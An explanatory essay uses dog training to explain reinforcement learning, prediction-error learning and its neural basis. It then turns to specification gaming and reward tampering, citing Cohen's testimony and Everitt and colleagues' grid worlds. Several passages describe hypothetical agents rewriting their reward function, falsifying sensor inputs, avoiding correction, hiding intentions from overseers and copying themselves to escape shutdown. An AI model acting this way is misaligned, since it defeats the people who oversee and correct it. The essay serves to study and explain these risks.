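# The dog-training analogy for reinforcement learning, and where it fails for superhuman agents

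## The comparison with a dog and its treats

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience to choose actions that bring it a higher numerical reward. People often explain it by comparing it to training a dog with treats. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, used the comparison before a committee of MPs on 25 January 2023 and described where it stops being reassuring.

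The exchange is Question 28 in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Tracey Crouch, a member of the committee, asked what risks AI systems pose to their users and to people who come across them in everyday life. Cohen answered with a different class of risk, saying that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He then offered an analogy that he called "actually pretty good".

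Cohen began with a dog trained with treats, which learns to pick actions that lead to treats. He meant this as an ordinary explanation of reinforcement learning. The method works, and he thought it broadly similar to the way people now train AI for long-term tasks. But if the dog finds the treat cupboard, it can feed itself without doing what its owner wants. Its appetite and training haven't changed, but it no longer needs to perform the trick to get a treat. Finally, Cohen asked the MPs to imagine walking into the woods with a bag of treats to train a bear, giving or withholding them according to what the bear did. He said the bear would probably take them by force. An owner can put a latch on the cupboard, but the bear is a harder case because withholding treats only works on an animal that cannot overpower the trainer.

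Cohen concluded that an AI that can take over its training process will behave completely differently from one that cannot. If the AI can gain power in the world and intervene in its own feedback, "that would actually be what its algorithm tells it to do". Most of the argument depends on this point. Cohen's bear uses force because it gets more treats that way than by performing, not because it is malfunctioning or malicious. He added that such a system would direct as much energy as it could towards securing its hold on the reward and leave none for people, which is a further claim that needs its own argument.

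Cohen's testimony summarizes a paper he published in 2022 with Marcus Hutter and Maike Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who testified alongside him. A college news report of the hearing, *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI* (Mumby, 2023), attributes the remark about the treat cupboard to Osborne, but the transcript attributes it to Cohen.

### The vocabulary, with a dog learning to sit

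Computer scientists took the concept of reinforcement from B. F. Skinner's school of animal psychology, as the University of Iowa's *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) recounts. Two of them, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, won the 2024 Turing Award as the main developers of reinforcement learning, the method built on that concept.

Cohen describes that method in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent is a program that receives observations and rewards and outputs actions. It tries to learn how its actions, given everything that has happened so far, lead to future rewards, and it selects actions to maximize them.

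A dog learning to sit is an agent. It observes the kitchen, the trainer and the word "sit", and its possible actions include sitting, barking, jumping up and wandering off. Its reward is 1 when it gets a treat and 0 when it does not. At first the dog tries various actions, but only sitting after the word earns a 1. Over many repetitions, this changes what the dog expects, so it comes to sit when it hears the word. The dog then has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The dog's rule is roughly "when the trainer says 'sit', sit". In a program, the policy is a function that takes in the history of observations, actions and rewards and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action.

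Few useful tasks are over after one action, so the agent has to make a total large, and somebody has to decide how much of the future goes into the total. Write $r_t$ for the reward that follows the action at step $t$. An agent with a horizon of $m$ steps chooses its action at step $t$ to maximise the expected value of

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+m-1}.$$

Many designs replace the sharp cut-off with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, and maximise the expected value of

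$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

so that every extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

The choice of horizon or discount factor changes behaviour. Suppose the dog is in the hall beside a crumb worth a fifth of a treat, and the trainer in the kitchen is about to put the bag away. The dog can eat the crumb and miss the session, or it can walk to the kitchen, which earns nothing, and then sit twice for a treat each time. With a horizon of one step, the dog eats the crumb, because the crumb is worth 0.2 and the walk is worth 0. With a horizon of three steps, it goes to the kitchen, which is now worth 2. Discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$ makes the kitchen worth $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, so the dog still goes. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the kitchen is worth only 0.11, and the dog stays with the crumb.

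Cohen made much the same point in the interview. When his host suggested that only the next reward counts in teaching a dog a single trick, Cohen replied that a real dog probably plans further ahead, because it has to be in the same room as the trainer to get a reward. It may therefore go to that room because it knows that the trick will be rewarded there. He added that, in theory, one could probably also train a myopic dog, which counts only the next reward, to do tricks. Such a dog would sit on command but would be unlikely to cross the house in search of a cupboard.

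Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, are given the rules, so they start with a model of what their actions will do. An agent acting in the real world has to learn its model as it goes, because nobody has a complete set of rules to give it. Cohen's warning to the MPs covered only agents that learn such a model. He proposed that regulators target "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world", and he exempted systems that only predict. He also exempted systems that imitate people, arguing that an imitator would not take over the world any more than the person it copies would. Chatbots are somewhat hard to classify under this proposal. As Cohen described ChatGPT to Hear This Idea, it has learned both to produce plausible human text and to score well on a reward signal that its developers supply.

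### Which parts match

The trick, such as sitting, corresponds to the intended task, and the match is exact in that neither the dog nor the agent has direct access to what its trainer wants. The dog receives a word, the sight of a person and an occasional treat, just as the agent receives observations and a number. A trainer can see whether a dog is sitting, but nobody can tell at a glance whether a program has given sound medical advice, so the match is looser when it comes to checking.

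The treat corresponds to the reward, since training delivers each more or less often depending on behaviour. But a treat is food, and a dog with unlimited food stops eating when it is full. The reward is a number, and neither of the formulas above has a term for being full. A designer could add one, for example by capping the total reward, whereas a dog gets full without the trainer having to arrange it.

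The trainer's hand, the bag and the cupboard together correspond to the reward process, which is everything in the world that produces and delivers the reward, including people, sensors, code and wires. The comparison is exact on the point that Cohen needed, which is that the reward process is a physical thing in the same world that the agent acts in. But it understates how long the process can be. A treat only has to get from the trainer's hand to the dog's mouth, while a program's reward may start as a person's opinion, go through a keyboard and a network, and pass through some lines of code before the learning algorithm reads it. An agent could interfere at any of those places. In an interview with Obsolete, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, the interviewer suggested that an AI might want to control the people who decide its reward. Bengio, one of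 the pioneers of deep learning, answered that it might "just control the keyboard" on which they register approval. His *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024) states the worry more generally, saying that training systems to seek maximum reward opens the possibility of an AI "overtaking the reward system itself".

The dog corresponds to the agent in that both take in observations and choose actions, but they differ internally. As Cohen told a podcast host, "you don't have control over the program running inside the dog". A dog comes with appetites, a long memory, some fondness for its owner and a dislike of being shouted at. Engineers write the agent's learning program and can, for instance, give it a short planning horizon, which a trainer cannot do with a dog. The analogy therefore understates engineers' control. It also understates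 the problem they face if they don't use that control, because much of what keeps a real dog out of the treat cupboard is fondness for its owner and fear of a scolding. An agent has neither unless somebody builds it in or training happens to produce it.

The bear is the loosest match. A bear is stronger than its trainer but no cleverer, and it takes the bag as soon as it wants it. The agent that worried Cohen would win by planning. When another member, Stephen Metcalfe, suggested that people could simply turn the agent off, Cohen replied that something much smarter than people would presumably avoid arousing suspicion while they could still do so, and might first copy its code to a machine that nobody knew about. The bear comparison shows that the agent would be more powerful than its trainer, but it gives a poor idea of how people would lose control, because a person attacked by a bear knows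 it has happened, while people might not notice such an agent escaping their control.

### What "superhuman" means

Crouch had earlier asked Cohen to define superhuman AI, and Cohen said it would be AI that "for pretty much any task we can do, it could do it better". He preferred to speak of tasks because the ability to complete a task is a bit more concrete than intelligence, which is hard to pin down. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not superhuman in Cohen's sense. A superhuman agent is better than people at almost every task, including planning against people who are trying to stop it.

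The bear stands for this last ability. Cohen was more explicit in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, writing that by "sufficiently advanced" AI he meant AI capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to. He did not expect merely human-level AI to pose an existential risk, except by helping people to build something more advanced. This threshold differs from the one he gave the MPs. A system might do nearly every job better than the person who now does it and still lose to several billion people who act together and control the power supply. A system that is worse than people at many tasks might still be good enough at the few that matter for seizing control. The argument about the bear depends on the ability to win, and general superiority is at best a rough guide to that. Cohen did not claim to know when either would arrive. He told the committee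 that there was a small chance of "something like this" within five years and a chance that it would not come for another sixty.

### Two claims in one comparison

The comparison implies two claims, one much better supported than the other. The first, which hardly anybody disputes, is that reward shapes behaviour as long as the trainer controls the treats. Animal trainers rely on this, as do engineers who use reinforcement learning to train programs to play games.

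The other claim is that reward stops producing the trick once the agent can take the treats for itself. Cohen thought this follows from the same algorithm, and a simple example shows why. If a dog gets ten treats for ten sits in a training session, and the cupboard holds two hundred, a dog that always chooses whatever leads to the most treats will sit while the cupboard is locked and raid it when it is open. The dog follows the same rule in both cases but has more options when the cupboard is open.

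But the arithmetic assumes that the dog knows about the cupboard or can find out about it, plans far enough ahead for the raid to be worthwhile, and can get away with it. It also assumes that the dog chooses by expected treats, but a dog that has sat on command for ten years may do so out of habit, even when the cupboard is open. The most disputed step in the argument is probably the assumption that training with reward gives an agent the aim of getting reward, rather than just habits that led to reward in the past.

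A thousand good training sessions with the cupboard locked cannot settle the claim about the open cupboard, because they are evidence about what the dog does when the door is locked. Cohen made a stronger claim to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, that running a system through a bunch of tests "is not going to help much" in finding out whether it would do something truly catastrophic. That seems to go too far. A trainer can leave a small cupboard open on purpose and watch, and if the dog raids it every time, the test has revealed a problem. It is harder to interpret the result if the dog leaves the cupboard alone, at least if the dog is clever enough to notice the trainer watching.

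## What the comparison gets right about learned expectations

Dogs and reinforcement learners both learn to expect reward before it arrives, and much the same equations describe how they do it. This is the best-supported part of the comparison. It matters for the treat cupboard example because it explains which things in the kitchen a dog will learn to expect treats from.

### From stamped-in responses to expectations

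Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) starts from the premise that if an animal responds differently to the same situation on two occasions, the animal must have changed. His law of effect, which grew out of experiments on cats solving puzzles, describes that change. According to the law, as reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect*, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, so it is more likely to recur when the situation does. Discomfort weakens the connection.

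As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains, Thorndike thought that reward automatically stamps in a bond between a situation and a response. Under Thorndike's law, the animal comes to feel like making the response, but it doesn't anticipate anything.

Ivan Pavlov's dogs seemed to anticipate food. As Crair (2025) recounts in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, Pavlov found that a dog will salivate at a bell or a flashing light that reliably comes before food. If the bell keeps sounding and no food comes, the dog gradually stops salivating at it.

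An animal can fail to learn about a cue even when the cue always comes shortly before food, as Leon Kamin showed with rats in the late 1960s. A rat first learns that a light means food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows the two together. The rat goes on treating the light as a sign of food but learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicted the food and the sound added no new information. Psychologists call this blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit it with establishing that animals learn mainly from violated predictions.

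### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this idea into a formula. On each trial, the expectation attached to every cue that is present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha \Bigl( r - \sum_j V_j \Bigr).$$

$V_i$ is the expectation attached to cue $i$, $\Delta V_i$ is the change in it, and $r$ is the reward on this trial. The sum adds up the expectations attached to all the cues $j$ that are present, including $i$. The bracket is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the animal corrects on each trial. (Rescorla and Wagner wrote $\lambda$ where this version has $r$, and they split $\alpha$ into one factor for the cue and another for the outcome.)

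Suppose a treat is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and the dog sits every time it hears "sit". The dog starts with no expectation, so the first treat produces an error of 1 and raises the expectation to 0.20. The second treat is less surprising, so the error is 0.80, and the expectation rises by a fifth of that, 0.16, to 0.36. The dog learns less from each treat than from the one before, and its expectation reaches 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67 after the next three.

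Now the trainer says "sit", the dog sits, and no treat comes. The error is $0 - 0.67 = -0.67$, and the expectation falls by a fifth of that, to 0.54. If the trainer keeps withholding treats, the expectation falls below 0.1 on the ninth unrewarded sit, which is the fading that Pavlov saw.

The rule also reproduces blocking. If a dog's expectation after "sit" has climbed almost to 1 and the trainer starts blowing a whistle along with the word, the dog's total expectation is already almost 1 when the treat arrives. The error is therefore close to 0, and the whistle gains almost nothing. If the trainer gives two treats instead of one, the error rises to about 1 and the whistle gains about 0.2. In animal experiments, changing the size of the reward also allows learning about the added cue to resume.

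But the rule treats a whole trial as one event and ignores the order of what happens within it, so it can't explain why a dog that has learned that a bell means food will also start salivating at a light that comes before the bell, even when no food follows on those trials. The bell leads the dog to expect food and none comes, so the rule gives a negative error and predicts that the light will become a sign of *no* food.

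### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limitation in the 1980s. Sutton had studied psychology as an undergraduate, and he told Crair that he was "mining the psychological literature for animals". Their method, temporal-difference learning, updates expectations from moment to moment and lets a later expectation stand in for a reward that has not yet come. The error at step $t$ is

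$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and the learner then changes its expectation to

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\, \delta_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $s_{t+1}$ is the next one. $V(s)$ is the total future reward the learner expects from situation $s$, with later rewards discounted. As before, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The error $\delta_t$ is positive when things turn out better than the learner expected a moment ago, which can happen because a reward arrived or because the new situation is more promising than the old one.

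Dog trainers use this with a clicker, a device that makes a sharp noise at the moment the dog does the right thing. Suppose a new dog hears "sit", sits, hears a click and then gets a treat. We again use $\alpha = 0.2$, and set $\gamma = 1$ to keep the numbers simple.

| Repetition | Error when the treat arrives | Expectation at the click, afterwards | Expectation at "sit", afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
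| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The expectation at the click grows exactly as the expectation at "sit" did for the first dog, because the treat follows the click directly. The expectation at the word doesn't change on the first repetition, because the click is still worth nothing. On the second repetition the click is worth 0.20, so hearing it produces a positive error, and a fifth of that error is added to the expectation at the word. With enough repetitions both expectations approach 1 and the treat no longer produces an error. The error now occurs when the trainer says the word, because the dog can't predict when that will be.

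The same error can train actions as well as expectations. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not find out until it reaches a dead end many steps later, and then it has to work out which turn was wrong. Once the rat has learned what each junction is worth, the wrong turn produces a negative error immediately, and the rat can become less inclined to take it. A program learning backgammon has the same difficulty, because it only finds out whether it has won when the game ends. Programmers have used temporal-difference learning to train programs to play backgammon and chess at master level.

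### Prediction errors in the brain

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared this error with recordings from single neurons in alert monkeys. The neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers already associated with reward. In one task, a small light came on, and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the burst now followed the light instead of the juice.

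On trials where the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate at exactly the time when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing happened at that moment except that the juice didn't arrive. This drop corresponds to the dog's $-0.67$. In a related experiment, the burst returned when the juice came half a second early or late, so the prediction also covered the reward's timing.

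Later experiments could show that dopamine causes learning, which recordings like these cannot. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 study in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking procedure. The rats then learned about the added cue, as expected if the dopamine burst acts as a prediction error.

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, replaced the natural reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in part of the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives dopamine. They gave mice an odour and followed it with stimulation on three trials out of four. In five mice, dopamine release gradually began to rise at the odour and to dip when the stimulation was omitted, though both effects were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to an unexpected drop of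 water. The other half of the study is better evidence. In mice that had not learned the task, the team stimulated neurons in the same region, of a type whose activity resembles a learned expectation, using steady pulses and rising and falling ramps. Dopamine release followed the temporal-difference error of each pattern rather than the pattern itself, which suggests that the circuit computes the error without having to learn how.

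Campbell and colleagues also estimated the circuit's discount factor at about 0.53 per second. At that rate, a treat ten seconds away is worth less than 0.2 per cent of a treat now, which would give a dog very little reason to cross the house for it. Another group estimated about 0.9 in mice, which makes the same treat worth 35 per cent of an immediate one, so the number is far from settled.

Other findings fit the theory badly. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that dopamine can climb steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, though one modified version of the theory can explain this. They consider dopamine's role in learning without any reward a more serious problem. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* adds that dopamine in one part of the striatum, the larger structure that includes the nucleus accumbens, fits an error based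 only on the stimulus, not on everything the animal expects. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will probably either greatly improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it.

The comparison with dog training could hold under either outcome, because it depends on animals learning from the difference between what they expected and what they got. Kamin found good evidence of this without recording from neurons.

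### Habit and planning

A dog can do everything described so far without knowing where treats come from. Training has attached a value to the word "sit", but that value contains no information about the treat being liver or the trainer keeping the bag in a cupboard. An agent that acts only on such stored values or tendencies is acting from habit. In model-based planning, an agent instead chooses actions by predicting their consequences with a learned model of the world.

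In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the classic evidence that rats learn more than habits. They gave each rat one run a day through a maze, with or without food in the goal box. Some rats found no food until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well on day 12 as rats that had found food every day.

The rats improved much too quickly for the rules above to explain. In the simple version of temporal-difference learning, the first food in the goal box raises the expectation only at the last step before it. Each further run carries that expectation about one step back towards the entrance, just as it reached the word "sit" later than the click. The rats had evidently already learned the layout and used it once there was food to reach. A defender of Thorndike could reply that leaving the maze was itself a reward, and that the unfed rats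 had been learning from it all along. The reply has some merit, but it doesn't easily explain why their performance changed so abruptly after one meal.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, designed a more direct test. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind independently of the lever. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the lever had delivered sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food.

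The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls. This result is convincing because the lever was empty during the test, so no rat had ever pressed it and received food that it disliked. No prediction error could therefore have lowered the value of pressing. The rats must have combined two separate facts, that the lever brings these pellets and that these pellets are now disgusting. Both groups had been ill and had acquired an aversion of similar strength, so general malaise doesn't explain the difference.

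Later experiments gave mixed results. Balleine and colleagues report that in several of them, rats pressed a lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness, but Rescorla found an effect without that extra taste. In the study by Balleine and colleagues, rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get sucrose. Illness alone made the rats cut back on the action next to the reward but not on the earlier one. Tasting the sucrose again reduced the earlier action too. After long training, rats tend to keep pressing for food that they no longer want. This fits the example of a dog that has sat on command for ten years and keeps sitting beside an open cupboard.

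Animals mix habit with planning, and engineers can build programs that do either. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems in general plausibly have a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something that deserves to be called acting for reasons.

### Opening the cupboard for the first time

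Suppose a dog has never opened the treat cupboard but has watched the trainer take the bag out of it every morning. It also knows that the bag holds treats, and it has learned from the kitchen door that doors move when pushed. A dog that can plan can combine these facts and predict that pushing the cupboard door will lead to treats, although it has never had a treat for doing so. Adams and Dickinson's rats made the same sort of inference about the lever. If the cupboard holds two hundred treats, the dog can predict, before it has ever tried, that opening the cupboard is worth far more than sitting on command.

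A dog that learned purely by habit could only discover how to raid the cupboard by chance. Opening the cupboard has never led to a reward, so no prediction error has raised the value of opening it. Suppose a successful raid takes three actions in a row (walking to the cupboard, nosing the door open and pulling down the bag), and the dog chooses the right action a twentieth of the time at each stage. It will get all three right, on average, once in 8,000 attempts.

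If the treat bag comes out of the cupboard before every session, the cupboard is an early cue for treats, just as "sit" was an early cue for the click. Temporal-difference learning then attaches some expectation of treats to the cupboard itself. A dog with no idea that it could open the cupboard door may still hang around in front of it, which may improve the odds that it opens the door by accident.

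One lucky raid yields two hundred treats, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the habit learner's value for pulling at the bag jumps from 0 to 40, while its value for sitting never gets above 1. A few more raids raise the values of the earlier steps, first the door and then the walk across the kitchen. At one chance in 8,000, a real dog might never find the treats, but engineers can run a program through millions of trials, and in two million it would find them by chance about 250 times. Habit is therefore weak protection against any shortcut within reach during training, but much better protection against a scheme that has to work the first time, because the learner has no earlier successes to build on.

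### What the expectation attaches to

A learned expectation of reward attaches to whatever predicts reward, and the trainer's approval is only one possible predictor. Neither update rule has a term for whether the trainer was pleased. When a trainer says "good dog" and then hands over a treat, the dog learns that praise predicts food, but it can learn the same about the smell of liver or the sight of the cupboard door.

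Blocking can even keep a dog from associating praise with treats. If the dog has already learned that the rustle of the bag means a treat, and the trainer only later starts saying "good dog" as the bag rustles, the treat is no surprise, so the dog barely learns to expect one from the praise. When the dog sits, hears "good dog" and looks delighted, the trainer would naturally conclude that it values the praise. To check this, the trainer would have to separate the praise from the rustle, for instance by praising the dog without touching the bag. It becomes harder to tell which of several possible sources an agent credits with its reward once the agent can reason about them.

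In some experiments, reward doesn't involve a trainer's judgement. Schultz and colleagues mention studies in which rats could press a bar to stimulate their own brains through an implanted electrode. The rats often chose the bar over food and sex. Some of the most effective electrode sites lay on pathways associated with dopamine neurons.

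## Cheating on the trick and taking the treats

A dog has two different ways to get treats that its trainer never meant to give. It can learn that a half-hearted crouch passes for a sit, or it can open the cupboard where the treats are kept. The crouch is specification gaming, which means meeting the stated criterion for reward in a way its author did not intend. Opening the cupboard is reward tampering, which means changing the reward process itself, or the information that reaches it, to receive more reward. "Reward hacking" is an umbrella term for both.

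A trainer who notices that the dog is crouching instead of sitting can withhold the treat until it sits properly, because the trainer still controls the treats. Stricter standards make no difference once the dog has opened the treat cupboard, because its treats no longer depend on the trainer's judgment.

### The Paris dog

Michael Osborne described a case of specification gaming at the hearing where Cohen talked about a bear. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want", and illustrated this with a story about a dog in Paris in 1908. The dog rescued a child from the Seine and got a piece of steak. It rescued another and got more steak, and soon it was rescuing a child every other day. An investigation found that the dog was patrolling the banks and pushing children in.

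The story does date from 1908 or earlier. The New York Times' *Dog a Fake Hero* (1908) is datelined Paris, 22 January, and introduces it as "a good story" then circulating. The story came up because Louis Lépine, the prefect of police, had decided to use dogs on lonely beats at the edge of the city. The dog was a Newfoundland that had been a candidate at a recent field trial, and its owner lived by the river just outside Paris. The correspondent was repeating what others said and did not claim to have seen any of it.

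By May, a version of the story in *News Items*, a column in the New Zealand newspaper the Colonist, had the dog on Lépine's probationary police staff. It saves at least one child a day while the police hunt for a maniac who is throwing children into the river. The police eventually dismiss the dog in disgrace.

An almost identical story is 23 years older. Clara French's letter to the Spectator, *A Ruse Dog* (1885), described a Newfoundland that pulled a boy out of Lake Ontario and was given cakes and sweets for it. The next day the children only patted the dog, so it pushed one of them off the pier and fetched him out. French had the story second-hand, and she set it near Kingston, New York, although that Kingston is on the Hudson River and the one on Lake Ontario is in Canada. Within three months the Taranaki Herald had reprinted it in New Zealand in *Another Dog Story*, remarking that French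 had left out what the dog got for the second rescue.

Paris did have Newfoundlands that trained for river rescue. *Training Dog Police*, an undated newspaper item, describes them practising near Notre-Dame on dummies thrown into the water. But the two versions of the story, set on different continents, have the same breed doing the same trick for food, and neither names a witness, so it is more likely a travelling anecdote than a real event. French's dog would also have had to work out, after a single reward for a rescue, that pushing a child in would let it earn another. Osborne told the Paris version as fact. The story illustrates specification gaming well but is very weak evidence about dogs.

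The incentive in the story is real even if the story isn't true. Suppose people by the river give a dog a steak for every rescue, and one child a month falls in by accident. A dog that only rescues earns one steak a month. A dog that also pushes in a child every other day earns about sixteen. The second dog makes about sixteen times as many rescues, but the people rewarding it wanted fewer children in the water, and there are now about sixteen times as many. They still control the steaks, though, and can stop giving them once they find out what the dog is doing.

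Ring and Orseau (2011) give a plainer example in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon discovers that it can do both by turning in circles, which satisfies the criterion exactly as written without tampering with the reward process.

### Rats with a switch for their own reward

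In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. This gave the rats direct access to something that worked like reward.

The rats quickly became hooked on pressing the bar. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) says they even forgot to eat and sleep. This goes further than the preference for the bar that Schultz and colleagues describe, since a rat could prefer the bar during a test and still eat afterwards.

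The experiment shows that reward can occur without whatever normally causes it. The current did not feed the rats or benefit them in any other obvious way, yet they kept pressing. This did not require foresight, since an animal that learned purely by habit would end up doing the same.

But the rats did not tamper with anything. Olds and Milner implanted the electrodes and connected the bar, and they wanted to study the pressing. No rat had to discover that its reward depended on a particular place in its brain, or plan how to reach it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether an agent would look for such a place.

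The rat experiment is also weak evidence about an agent whose thinking stays intact. The current went into the rat's brain, so a rat that neglected its food may have had impaired judgement. If it was trying to get as much stimulation as possible over its lifetime, neglecting food was a bad strategy. Suppose a rat presses the lever 500 times an hour without a break and dies after four days, having pressed 48,000 times. A rat that spends thirteen hours a day eating and sleeping manages only 5,500 presses a day, but its total passes the dead rat's on the ninth day. An agent that planned far ahead would likewise keep itself alive to collect more reward. The rat that starves at the lever is therefore a poor guide to what a planning agent would do with control of its reward, and it probably makes such an agent seem more harmless than it would be.

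### Three places to tamper

A program's reward usually comes from another program, which Everitt and colleagues call the implemented reward function. It takes in information about the world and puts out a number. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the reward that the agent observes at step $t$ is

$$R_t = f_t\bigl(o_t(s_t)\bigr).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $o_t$ is the process, such as a camera, that turns this state into information for the reward function, and $f_t$ is the reward function. Both $o$ and $f$ have time subscripts because they can change, and the agent may cause the change.

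A gaming agent leaves $o$ and $f$ alone. It looks for a state of the world that scores highly but that nobody wanted, such as a robot turning in circles.

An agent can instead change $f$ directly, by rewriting the reward function's code or altering its output. Everitt and colleagues note that people sometimes call this wireheading, a name that alludes to electrodes in the brain, though other writers use the word for reward tampering in general. Their example is partly real. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets players run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and players have used it. A capable agent that found the bug could set its own score without finishing a level.

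Engineers often train the reward function on human feedback because a good one is hard to write by hand. The agent can then also cheat by influencing the feedback, which changes what $f$ becomes. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one, replacing its reward function with a version that always gives the maximum reward. Avoiding a correction also counts as feedback tampering, even if the agent never touches the code.

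Finally, the agent can falsify the inputs by changing $o$. A self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. The reward function is intact and gives the correct reward for the position it receives, but that position is false. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming. Tampering and gaming overlap here, and no definition is likely to separate them completely.

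Changing the reward function is harder to penalise than giving it misleading inputs. A designer could in principle write a reward function based on everything the agent has done, with a penalty for covering the camera. A penalty for replacing the reward function doesn't work in the same way, because once the agent has replaced the function, the old one can no longer impose the penalty.

### Rocks and diamonds

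Everitt and colleagues work through these possibilities in a small grid world. The agent walks from square to square and can push rocks and diamonds. Its task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. In the basic version, the reward at each step is

$$R_t = (\text{diamonds in goal area}) - (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Nothing in this version lets the agent change the formula, so an agent that maximises its reward does the task.

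The next version puts the reward function inside the grid. Two numbers now set what diamonds and rocks are worth:

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each number has its own square, and the number flips between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent steps on it. Another square holds the user, who sets the numbers correctly, to $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, whenever the agent visits. The numbers start out reversed, so the agent initially gets reward for rocks. The designers are relying on the agent to visit the user and stay off the two number squares.

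Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, all of which fit in the goal area. Once the agent finishes moving objects, it gets the same reward at every step. The intended reward is what the correct numbers would give for the same arrangement.

| What the agent does | Reward it observes per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings both rocks | 2 | −2 |
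| Avoids the user, flips the diamond number to +1 and brings everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward picks the bottom row. Its reward is highest when both numbers are $+1$. The rock number starts at $+1$, so the agent needs to step on only one square. It must also avoid the user, because a visit would make rocks lower its reward.

The horizon matters here, as it did with the crumb in the hall. If tampering takes ten steps longer than the honest route, the agent gives up ten steps at a reward of 1 and then gets 2 more per step than the honest route would give. It breaks even after five steps at the higher reward. The agent will tamper if it looks more than fifteen steps ahead from the point where the honest route starts producing reward, and otherwise it won't.

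The last version keeps the reward formula unchanged but lets the agent feed it false input. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is calculated from that view. Stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to the view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping a small picture to the camera lens. The fake diamond stays in view wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to push a real diamond anywhere.

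An agent that tapes over its own camera can no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that this gives the agent some reason to keep its view accurate, as long as the reward function uses the same camera. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and still see where it is going.

These results all concern what would bring the agent more reward. The agent still has to find the squares and learn what they do. Everitt and colleagues expect the incentives to matter mainly for agents capable enough to exploit them, and they wrote the paper largely to propose designs that remove those incentives.

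### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau had already studied input tampering using variants of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which no real computer could run. They placed a device called a delusion box, which can replace any of the agent's observations, between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent writes the program that the box runs. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

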